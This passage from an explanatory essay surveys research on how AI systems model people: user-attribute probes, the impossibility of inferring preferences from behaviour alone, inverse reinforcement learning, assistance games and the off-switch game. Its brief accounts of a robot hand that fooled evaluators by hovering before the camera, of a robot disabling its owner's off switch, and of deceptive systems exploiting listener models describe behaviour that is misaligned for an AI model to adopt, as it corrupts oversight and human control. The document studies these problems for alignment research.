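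Correcting a guess can have side effects too. When Holmov and colleagues steered one attribute in Llama, 37% of the answers about the other twelve also flipped. A user who corrects the chatbot's guess about their education might unknowingly change its guess about their income. Yan and colleagues likewise could remove the influence of one demographic cue without disturbing another only for some models and attributes. More generally, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds in three language models that the directions that best reveal truthfulness or sentiment are not the ones that best steer it. Engineers may therefore need one direction to read a model's guess and another to change it, and would have to check that both concern the same thing.

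For these reasons, a readout is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If steering a model's guess about a user's gender changes the career advice it gives, its developers have found something to fix. But they may have tested for the wrong thing if a probe finds no sign of such a guess. This limitation matters most for systems that might deceive people, since *Language Models Model Us* argues that a good model of the listener helps a deceptive system stay believable.

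Even a faithful readout shows only the model's estimate of the user. Holmov and colleagues averaged the user vectors from all their conversations to find each model's default user. In all three models, this was a well-meaning European man with a middle income and no political leanings, though the models had high confidence only in his good intentions. People who reveal little about themselves may get answers suited to him, and a dashboard could at most help them notice this.

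## Why a machine needs assumptions about behaviour to learn what people want

A machine could predict everything its partner will do and still pursue the wrong goal. In the kitchen experiments, the designers set the goal by fixing how many points each soup earned, so the machine only had to work out how the other cook would behave. Most requests don't come with a score, and the second argument for human models is that a machine needs information about people to work out the missing goal.

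### How many bits a goal takes

In a 2019 comment on *Thoughts on Human Models*, Rohin Shah argued that a machine could do a vast number of things, and only a few of them are what its users want. Picking those out takes many bits of information about people, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that rules out half of the remaining options. He concluded that a system with all these bits can model people, though perhaps only implicitly.

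Ten bits of information are enough to find the one right plan among 1,024, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Everyday tasks have many more possible outcomes. If a robot has to tidy 30 objects and each could go in any of eight places, there are 8³⁰ (or 2⁹⁰) arrangements, so singling out one takes 90 bits. The owner probably won't insist on one exact arrangement, and if about a million (2²⁰) would do, the robot needs only 70 bits. In general, it needs log₂(N/M) bits to find one of M acceptable options among N.

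Not all of these bits have to be about people. A strong Go program chooses among up to 361 points at every move, so specifying its moves over a whole game takes far more than 70 bits, but nearly all of those bits follow from the rules of Go, which fit on a page. Protein folding is similar, since engineers can score a program's predictions against measured structures, and nobody's wishes affect the shape of the protein. For narrow tasks like these, the bits about people are few enough for someone to write down. Tidying is different because physics rules out very few arrangements. A robot needs information about people to work out that the scissors go in a drawer and the toothbrush goes by the sink.

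Having the bits of information is also not quite the same as having a human model. A list of where one family keeps its 30 objects would contain all the bits but wouldn't help with another family. Shah's argument is therefore most convincing for machines that take requests nobody listed in advance, because they have to work out new answers from what they already know about people.

### What the critics of human models concede

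Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on safe systems that do not model people, but they acknowledge four difficulties.

One reason to give a machine a model of people is that it makes the machine more useful. If a system could prove theorems or manufacture objects with atomic precision but knew nothing about people, someone would still have to turn what people need into problems that don't refer to people. Kumar and Garrabrant add that giving everyone access to such a system, however powerful, would not obviously lead to a future that reflects people's values.

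A precisely stated objective tends to leave out something people care about, which is one reason researchers look for ways to give looser instructions and have the machine work out the details. Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a machine could do this without modelling people. Their view is close to Shah's argument, because the details the machine has to work out are the missing bits.

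A machine can also get information about people from the task itself, even if human data is kept out of its training. For example, a specification for a city's transport system almost has to describe the passengers.

The remaining difficulty would arise even if designers could specify every goal perfectly, because modelling people may be the best way to do some jobs. To automate a job well, designers might want to copy certain human ways of thinking, and the copy could contain a lot of information about human preferences that they can't easily separate out.

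### One choice, three explanations

A machine can't infer what people want from their behaviour alone, however much of it the machine observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The result applies to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour.

Suppose a customer in a canteen picks cake over fruit every day. At least three explanations fit.

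| What the customer wants | How the customer chooses | What a helpful machine should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Picks what they want | Cake |
| Fruit | Reliably picks the wrong thing | Fruit |
| Neither in particular | Takes cake out of habit | Either |

All three explanations predict that the person will eat cake tomorrow. The machine could watch for a year without learning which one is true, even though how it should help depends on the answer.

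Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into a policy, π = p(R). The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Any pair that produces the person's policy is compatible with the evidence. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is simple, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

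Researchers already knew that the same behaviour can fit more than one set of rewards. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which choice is best or the order of preference. Watching someone who always acts optimally in many different environments can resolve other ambiguities. The problem Armstrong and Mindermann identify is worse, because they show that a machine can't tell what a person wants even from a complete description of what the person would do in every possible situation.

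The potential loss is large. If the preferred dish is worth 1 point to the customer and the other dish is worth 0, a machine that always serves cake may lose the whole point every time. Tossing a coin instead would limit the average loss to half a point. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some compatible reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

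### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One would hope that this rule, known as Occam's razor, would also reject the customer who always fails to get fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd:

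- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs their policy.
- The person's only wish is to do exactly what they do, and they always succeed.
- The person's only wish is to avoid doing what they do, and they always fail.

Each of these pairs needs only a few more instructions than a program for the policy itself. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because any such pair can be used to produce the policy.

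Another problem is that reversing both the planner and the reward function in a correct description of a person leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. In the reversed description, the person wants the opposite of what they really want, but plans in a way that reliably achieves the opposite of what they want, so the two reversals cancel out. The reversed program is barely longer than the correct one, and the difference is too small to rely on, since switching to another programming language can change the lengths by more.

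Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible description is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full description would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does. In the canteen, choosing between three equally likely explanations takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, extra bits of information, which have to come from somewhere other than the customer's choices.

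This part of the argument is a conjecture with a gap. A sensible description of someone's behaviour may well be complicated, but so is the shortest program for it. If brains worked by having a planner serve a reward function, the shortest program might contain both. One could also object that physicists use Occam's razor even though a theory could list every event in history as an initial condition and have no laws. But a physicist who only wants predictions can use any theory that predicts correctly, while a machine meant to help someone has to set aside their mistakes and act on the reward function alone. Reversing both the planner and the reward function would remain a problem even if the conjecture were false, so simplicity does seem insufficient.

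### What kind of assumption would help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can establish these assumptions. In the canteen, it would be enough to assume that people usually pick what they prefer. A common version of this assumption is that people choose partly at random but favour better options.

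A machine that asks the customer what they want still needs assumptions about behaviour. Saying "I wish I'd had the fruit" is also behaviour, and the machine has to assume that the customer means it and isn't trying to sound healthy. The customer may also have false beliefs, for example that the kitchen never washes the fruit. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) mentions earlier methods for inferring goals together with mistaken beliefs. With these methods, the machine has to work out beliefs as well as goals from the same choices.

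Examining how a person makes decisions might help a machine learn what they want. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. If her decision procedure estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money; if it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad, she wants to flatter him. Both procedures lead her to call in this hand, but someone who could read them would know which motive she had. This works only if the parts labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" represent those things, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

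### Stronger assumptions and active tests

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the assumption. It considers a machine watching someone who is still learning a task. If the machine assumes only that the learner's average loss from bad choices eventually disappears, it can find out the learner's favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how they rank the others. If it assumes that the learner makes worse choices less often, according to a particular formula, it can estimate the whole reward function to within a known error. But the formula requires the learner to know exactly how good each option is, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fit people with limited abilities.

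Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied people who misperceive their own results. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how often each one succeeds, and favours those that seem to have worked. Suppose the user recognises every success but mistakes one failure in five for a success. An option that works half the time will seem to work 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6), and the user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option does work 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user it is watching. In simulations, their classifiers were right 50% of the time.

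Biechy and colleagues had more success detecting confirmation bias, where users discount evidence against what they already believe. If the observer makes an option fail several times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps trying. In simulations, this test told the two kinds of user apart almost completely within 16 rounds if the observer could make the user stay with the option, and within 27 if it had to wait for the user to choose it. They say that even 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive in practice, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. It remains open whether an observer could detect this bias without interfering.

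Biechy and colleagues' test succeeds because their observer considers only two kinds of user and knows how each would react. The observer would classify a stubborn user who has good reasons to keep trying as biased. The test's success doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose machine already knows how the person would respond to every test.

### Borrowing people's judgements of one another

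People work out what others want and often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions. Armstrong suggested in *Humans interpreting humans* that machines could use them too. For example, nearly everyone would accept that someone who turns red, shouts and punches you is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong attributes this agreement to people using similar mental machinery to judge one another and themselves. A machine could therefore treat one person's view of another's preferences and rationality as evidence about that other person.

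A commenter objected that what people regard as their goals may be only signals. An outsider who isn't human may struggle to tell whether anger is a friend's passing tantrum, a serious threat or a joke. People's judgements also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found systematic differences between how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even shared judgements may be wrong, since psychologists discovered many biases only recently.

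These are good reasons not to treat the shared judgements as infallible, but Armstrong claimed only that they are informative. They would easily rule out the explanation that the customer wants fruit and always fails to get it. They are less likely to settle whether someone who eats cake every day and regrets it every evening really wants cake. If the machine uses these judgements, it also has to learn how people interpret one another, and that knowledge is itself a human model.

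Armstrong thought it might eventually be enough to tell an AI system to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. He didn't expect this to produce exactly the right assumptions, but he thought it would come closer than other approaches.

Language models have made the idea easier to test, because they learn from text in which people constantly explain one another's choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the choice has something to do with small classes, and not with Brown coming first in the alphabet. Nothing in a standard statistical model of preferences favours one explanation over the other.

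Their method uses a language model to generate reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into a short list of qualities, such as emotional depth for films. It matches each quality to a direction in the 4,096 numbers that represent an option, and learns a person's preferences only along those directions. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the method predicted new choices better with these directions than with random ones. Participants could also correct what the system had inferred about them, which could improve its predictions further.

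The method gets part of the missing assumption from an implicit human model. But better predictions don't show that it has separated what people want from their mistakes, since all three explanations of the canteen customer's behaviour predict it equally well. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that estimating preferences and decision errors together predicted language models' choices better than estimating preferences alone, but this doesn't show that the method separated the two either. If participants know what they want, their corrections are more relevant evidence because they reflect participants' own views of it.

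Training on human feedback depends on similar judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to ratings that are probably less rational. Estimating how rational a rating is requires a view of what counts as a mistake.

### Wishes left behind in a room

A machine may be able to learn something about people's wishes without seeing anyone act. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Suppose Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to knock over the vase on the way. The vase is fragile but still intact after Alice has been walking around the room for some time, which suggests that she took care to avoid it.

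Their method considers many reward functions that Alice might have. For each, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the room as it is now:

p(room | reward) = Σ p(past, room | reward).

The method picks the reward function that makes the room's current state most probable, after allowing for prior expectations, and combines that function with the robot's instructions. The robot needs a model of how the room works, and the designers have to list the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases.

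The researchers compared this with following the instructions alone and with two general rules for avoiding side effects. One rule penalises any change to the listed features, and the other penalises making situations harder to reach than they would be if the robot did nothing.

| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inferring Alice's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
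| Avoid a vase | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Pick apples without being asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

The penalties use no information about what Alice wants, and one of them prevented damage in all three tests where the robot had to avoid something. Neither could help when Alice wanted something to change. The robot that inferred her wishes saw two apples in a basket and picked more. It also saw that one battery was missing while the train was still running, so it fetched the other battery. This fits Shah's argument, since a general rule may be enough to leave things as they are, but choosing which changes to make takes information about people. Alice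 might not always welcome this help, and Shah and colleagues warn that the robot could do a task it inferred instead of the one she gave it.

The robot broke the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from finding it intact. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because she might have had to walk around it. The method can also go wrong if it overestimates how long Alice has been in the room. If she had collected two apples and the robot assumed she had been there for a hundred time steps, it would infer that she doesn't much care for apples. The method also misses things people want but did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the air.

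An undisturbed surface can also be evidence of what people want. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet that has no footprints on it. The robot can reasonably infer that people avoid the carpet and that it should too. A machine built according to Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal would therefore be surrounded by information about people if it worked in a home, even if nobody had given it any human data.

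But the method still has to assume that Alice mostly acts in ways that serve her goals. If she hated vases but was very bad at breaking them, she would have left the room in the same state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later extended the method to simulated robots, using neural networks to work backwards from the present. The system could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single state, but that state came from a policy that already performed the skill optimally. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the system would infer from a room that people had left in a mess.

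## How explicit human models are built and used

Alice's robot had to assume that she mostly acts in ways that serve her goals. Before a machine can calculate with "mostly", someone has to turn it into numbers. The usual way is the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which goes back to work on choice by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × reward), so that

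p(action) = exp(β × reward of this action) / Σ exp(β × reward of each available action).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best option.

Suppose a person can have tea or coffee. Their favourite is worth 1 to them and the other drink is worth 0, and the machine starts by giving each drink a 50% chance of being the favourite. The person takes tea. At β = 1, a tea lover would do this with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and a coffee lover would do it 27% of the time. The machine should then raise its probability that the person prefers tea to 73%. At β = 5, the same choice would raise it to 99.3%.

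Each further cup of tea multiplies the odds by exp(β). At β = 1, two cups in a row make the machine 88% confident, and it needs five to reach the confidence it gets from one cup at β = 5. A cup of coffee cancels one cup of tea.

A well-known problem with the formula is that duplicating one option lowers the predicted chance of choosing the others. At β = 1, the predicted chance that a tea lover takes the only cup of tea on a tray drops from 73% to 48% if the tray also holds three identical cups of coffee instead of one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, avoid this by treating actions with equivalent results as a single action.

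### From single choices to reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this calculation to whole sequences of actions. In its probabilistic form it works roughly like this:

1. The designers list what the person might care about, which gives a set of candidate reward functions.
2. For each candidate, the program works out how much every available action would be worth in the long run to somebody with that reward function.
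3. The noisy-choice formula turns these values into probabilities.
4. The program multiplies together the probabilities of everything the person did, and shifts its confidence towards the candidates that made the record more likely.

Older methods of inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people act optimally. They searched for rewards under which the recorded behaviour would be the best possible. Usually many rewards fit, so the methods used a rule of thumb to pick one.

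The data are recordings of what someone did, and a researcher can read the result directly as a list of how much the person seems to care about each thing. The assumption that makes the inference possible, that β is positive, is also explicit. With it, the designers rule out in advance the canteen customer who reliably picks the wrong dish, whose β would be negative.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two problems with building a helper this way. First, a robot that copies the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the person. This is easy to fix. The second problem is harder, because the method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A person who wanted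 to teach would slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare beans are.

### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Their alternative is a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the machine act in the same world and receive the same score, which makes it a common-payoff game. The score depends on θ, which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ and learns more by watching. Because they share a score, the person gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, even without a separate reward for doing so.

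In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. If they do what is best for their own turn, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that they like staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, their own turn is worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so they lose 0.02 on their turn and gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although someone acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly one half.

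Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A robot that used inverse reinforcement learning did better after demonstrations meant to be instructive than after expert ones. The demonstrators were simulated too, so the experiment shows that teaching would help but doesn't show how well people teach.

Solving such games exactly is difficult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine can ignore the details of the past and keep only its current beliefs about θ, but it must still plan for how those beliefs could change. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that needs exponentially less computation and no longer requires the person to be rational. The assumption that the person knows θ is harder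 to remove. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a variant in which the person is still learning their own preferences.

### When the machine should ask or wait

Suppose a robot tidying an office finds a pile of old papers. Throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner if they are rubbish and −20 if they are not, and the robot is 80% sure they are rubbish.

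- If it throws them out now, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If it leaves them alone, the value is 0.
- If it says what it plans to do and waits, an owner who knows the papers will stop it when it is wrong, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting, even though the robot is fairly confident. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result for a robot that can disable its owner's off switch. If the owner always chooses rationally, leaving the switch alone is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

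The argument depends on the robot's human model. If lightning, rather than the owner, stopped the robot half the time, waiting would be worth half of 4, and the robot would do better to act. An owner's "stop" is valuable because it is more likely when the plan is bad. If the owner answers wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting only if e is below one third. And if the robot were certain that the papers were rubbish, any chance of a wrong answer would be a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait, for instance when a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler can reach a big red button. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when an imperfectly rational person first tells the robot about their preferences, the robot will keep deferring only if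 it remains uncertain.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to assistants built on language models. The assistant writes several guesses in ordinary language about what the user wants and gives each a weight. A language model then plays the user and answers a possible question under each guess. From these simulated answers, the assistant estimates how much asking would improve its eventual action, subtracts a penalty for bothering the user, and asks only if the result is better than acting at once.

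A robot has less reason to ask before acting when its mistakes can be undone. If the office owner could retrieve the papers from the bin with a penalty of only 1, throwing them out would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8. Asking first, with a penalty of 0.5, would be worth 7.5, so the robot should throw the papers out without asking. Asking was likewise often pointless for Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant when users could easily correct it.

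In a test of household planning, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions. The assistant asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also beat an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) hid some of a person's goals from several open-weight language models, and none of them asked any questions.

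This design needs no new data about people, because it builds its explicit human model from what the language model has already learned about them. Anyone can read the guesses. But language models also played the users in the tests. The researchers used one model to play the user and a different one as the assistant's model of the user. This makes the test fairer, though both may make the same mistakes about how people answer questions.

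### A robot that nobody can correct

An uncertain machine can still be impossible to correct if its human model is too literal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a robot that helps someone stack blocks into one of two shapes. After two blocks, a person who wants shape A must put the third at the side, while a person who wants shape B can put it at the side or on top equally well.

Say the robot starts out 20% confident in A. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational builder of A would always do that, and a perfectly rational builder of B would do it half the time, so the robot's confidence in A rises to

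0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still assigns B the higher probability, so it finishes B. If the person had put the block on top, the robot's probability for B would have risen to 1. No move on that turn will get the person shape A, and the same is true whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third. Raising β doesn't help, since the calculation already assumes that the person chooses perfectly.

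Designing the robot to interpret the person's actions as teaching solves this problem. Someone who wanted B and knew that the robot was watching would put the block on top, because that placement clearly indicates B. The robot can therefore infer that a block at the side means A. To make this inference, it models a person who ignores it, then a simple robot that learns from that person, and then a person who chooses moves with the simple robot in mind. It interprets the real person as the last of these. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of tasks, one round of this reasoning is enough to reach an optimal joint strategy.

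Critics of the approach worry about people who aren't trying to teach the robot anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that people can steer a robot more easily if it reads more into their actions, whether or not its model of them is accurate. That seems right for the block builder, who otherwise has no way to get shape A, but it is less reassuring for someone who put a block at the side without thinking.

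### Helping to build a house

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on tiny problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. Even the small grid used in the study allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The pair gains a point for each correct block placed or removed and loses a point for each wrong one.

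Standard reinforcement learning failed because nearly every block the assistant placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after much tuning, it built only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do about it. A neural network takes the history of the game as input, suggests the assistant's next action, estimates the points still to come, and predicts both which block belongs in each position of the finished house and what the person will do next. In training, the assistant searches through possible futures as AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, searches through moves. Unlike AlphaZero, which is given the rules and the score, AssistanceZero has to use its own predictions of the person's moves and the value of each block.

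With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training and used only the suggested actions, so the predictions evidently helped during training but were no longer needed to choose actions. A researcher could still stop the game at any point and check which house the assistant predicts the person is building.

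### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models as training partners for the assistant. Two learned to build houses for points through reinforcement learning, and one of these approximated the noisy-choice model. Three used behaviour cloning on 18 recorded games played by five people. The other three used a method called piKL to combine a behaviour-cloned model with planning.

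The idea behind piKL is to look for actions that score well while staying close to what a person would do. In its simplest form, it makes an action's probability proportional to

(probability that the clone takes it) × exp(β × value).

Suppose the clone takes option A 80% of the time and option B 20%, and B is worth one point more. The combined model takes B about 40% of the time at β = 1 and 97% at β = 5. If the clone had no preference between the options, the formula would reduce to the noisy-choice model. The combined model draws on people's habits from the recordings and uses planning to add some of the competence that a clone lacks. In Minecraft, the researchers approximated this model by using the clone's probabilities to guide a search.

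The table shows one model of each kind. Prediction error measures how poorly the model predicted what real people did when building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, approximating noisy choice | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
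| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based model builds much too fast and predicts people very poorly. The clone predicts individual moves best, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. The piKL model predicts nearly as well and keeps roughly a human pace, partly because the researchers considered pace when choosing how closely it should follow the clone. Assistants trained with piKL models also did best when paired with the other simulated builders, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. This is fairly strong evidence against using the noisy-choice formula to simulate people in a long task like building a wall, which can be done in many ways and which people approach with their own habits. It is weaker evidence against using the formula to interpret a single choice between drinks.

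### Diplomacy and human habits

Planning close to human play had already worked in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need allies to do well. An agent that trains only with copies of itself can learn to handle alliances in ways that no person does. In 2022, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues combined self-play with a penalty for departing from moves to which a model of human play gave high probability. Their agent came first in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in a version of the game without messages. Cicero, which Meta presented the same year, also negotiated in English. It planned with a piKL method, predicting the other players' moves from the board and the conversation and choosing its own in response. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

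These agents needed records of many thousands of human games, while the Minecraft builders used only 18. Researchers can inspect the moves that such an agent predicts for each player and compare them with the player's actual moves. They can't look up the reasons for those predictions, because the agent's model of human players is a neural network fitted to recorded moves.

### Sixteen people and an assistant

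Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero with 16 human participants, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate that kind of helper, in varying order. Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05 on a one-sided test). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitator.

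People particularly liked how the assistant responded to correction. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it would remove the rest of the extra row. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. A person is much more likely to remove a block if they want lower walls, so each removal changes the assistant's guess about the whole wall.

The comparison with the imitator is less informative than it looks, because Laidlaw and colleagues had few recordings of an expert helping. They also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human feedback, which they thought would be hard to set up in this game. The blueprint guaranteed that each participant knew exactly what they wanted, which is the central assumption of an assistance game. Someone designing their own house often wouldn't know this.

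Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and less reason to fool the user, because the judge would know the task.

### Predicting choices in general

The clones in Minecraft and Diplomacy are each limited to one game, but Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to predict human choices in general. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and what the participant has done so far. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the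 choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also worked with changed cover stories and on some new tasks. Lang and Forré (2025) mention in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that Centaur's internal activity could also help predict the brain activity of people doing the same task.

Many psychologists were unimpressed by Centaur. One objection is that a model can predict choices well without working like a mind. Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. A machine that used Centaur as its human model might therefore overestimate how many instructions its partner could remember.

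Centaur is an explicit human model, but it has no part labelled "goal" or "belief" to inspect. It also doesn't act, so a machine would have to use it as a simulated partner in training or consult it while planning. Good predictions in short laboratory tasks don't show how well either approach would work in a kitchen.

### What the partner thinks the machine is doing

People also form expectations about machines, and act on them. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person and a robot who need both a fire extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire. They can't talk, and each can fetch only one tool. The hydrant is closer to the person. If the robot expects the person to take the nearest tool regardless of what it does, it makes the long trip to the extinguisher, and the slower of the two needs 12 steps.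 If the robot heads for the hydrant instead, the person can see where it is going and fetch the extinguisher, and the slower of the two needs only 9.

To plan like this, the robot needs a model of how people guess its goal. Yu and colleagues assume that people start with a probability for each goal. After each move, people multiply each probability by how likely that move would be if the robot had that goal. If each step is twice as likely when the robot is going to the hydrant as when it is not, a person who starts with even odds will be 67% sure after one step and 89% sure after three.

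The calculation requires a model of how people expect a robot to move. Yu and colleagues assumed that people expect it to move like a person, so they used a model trained to imitate about 136,000 decisions by 152 people playing a simple grid game. It predicted 79% of new players' moves, compared with 45% when assuming that everyone takes the shortest path.

In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents. Each player could reach two of four goals, and the pair scored if both reached the same type. The agent trained with simulated people who guess its goal did significantly better than the other four. An agent trained with a plain clone did about as well as Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data. This fits the suspicion that the clone in the earlier Overcooked comparison lost partly because it had so little data, though the games are very different.

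The best partner was the one that assumed people draw sensible conclusions from its moves, yet people are apparently bad at this. In another part of the study, participants who watched an ordinary agent make a few moves guessed where it was going only slightly better than chance. That partner may have done well because it learned to move in ways that revealed its goal early. In a related test, people could read an agent's intentions much more easily if it had been trained to make them obvious.

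The model can also make the agent perform worse. In simulations with partners who paid no attention to the agent, the belief-based agent scored 0.58, while the agent trained with a plain clone scored 0.63. With partners who did try to guess, the belief-based agent scored higher, 0.77 to 0.66.

### What the evaluator thinks the machine has done

Mistaken beliefs about a machine can also distort the ratings people give its work. In a well-known case from 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators who thought it had succeeded gave it good marks. Lang and Forré propose to model what the evaluators believed. If the model included their belief that the hand was holding the ball, the system could treat the good marks as praise for holding it.

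Their human belief model has four parts:

- a list of features that the evaluator cares about, such as whether a program works or has a security hole;
- a function that gives the true strength of each feature in anything the machine might do;
- a function that gives the strength the evaluator believes each feature has, after seeing what they are shown;
- any limits already known on how much the evaluator might value each feature.

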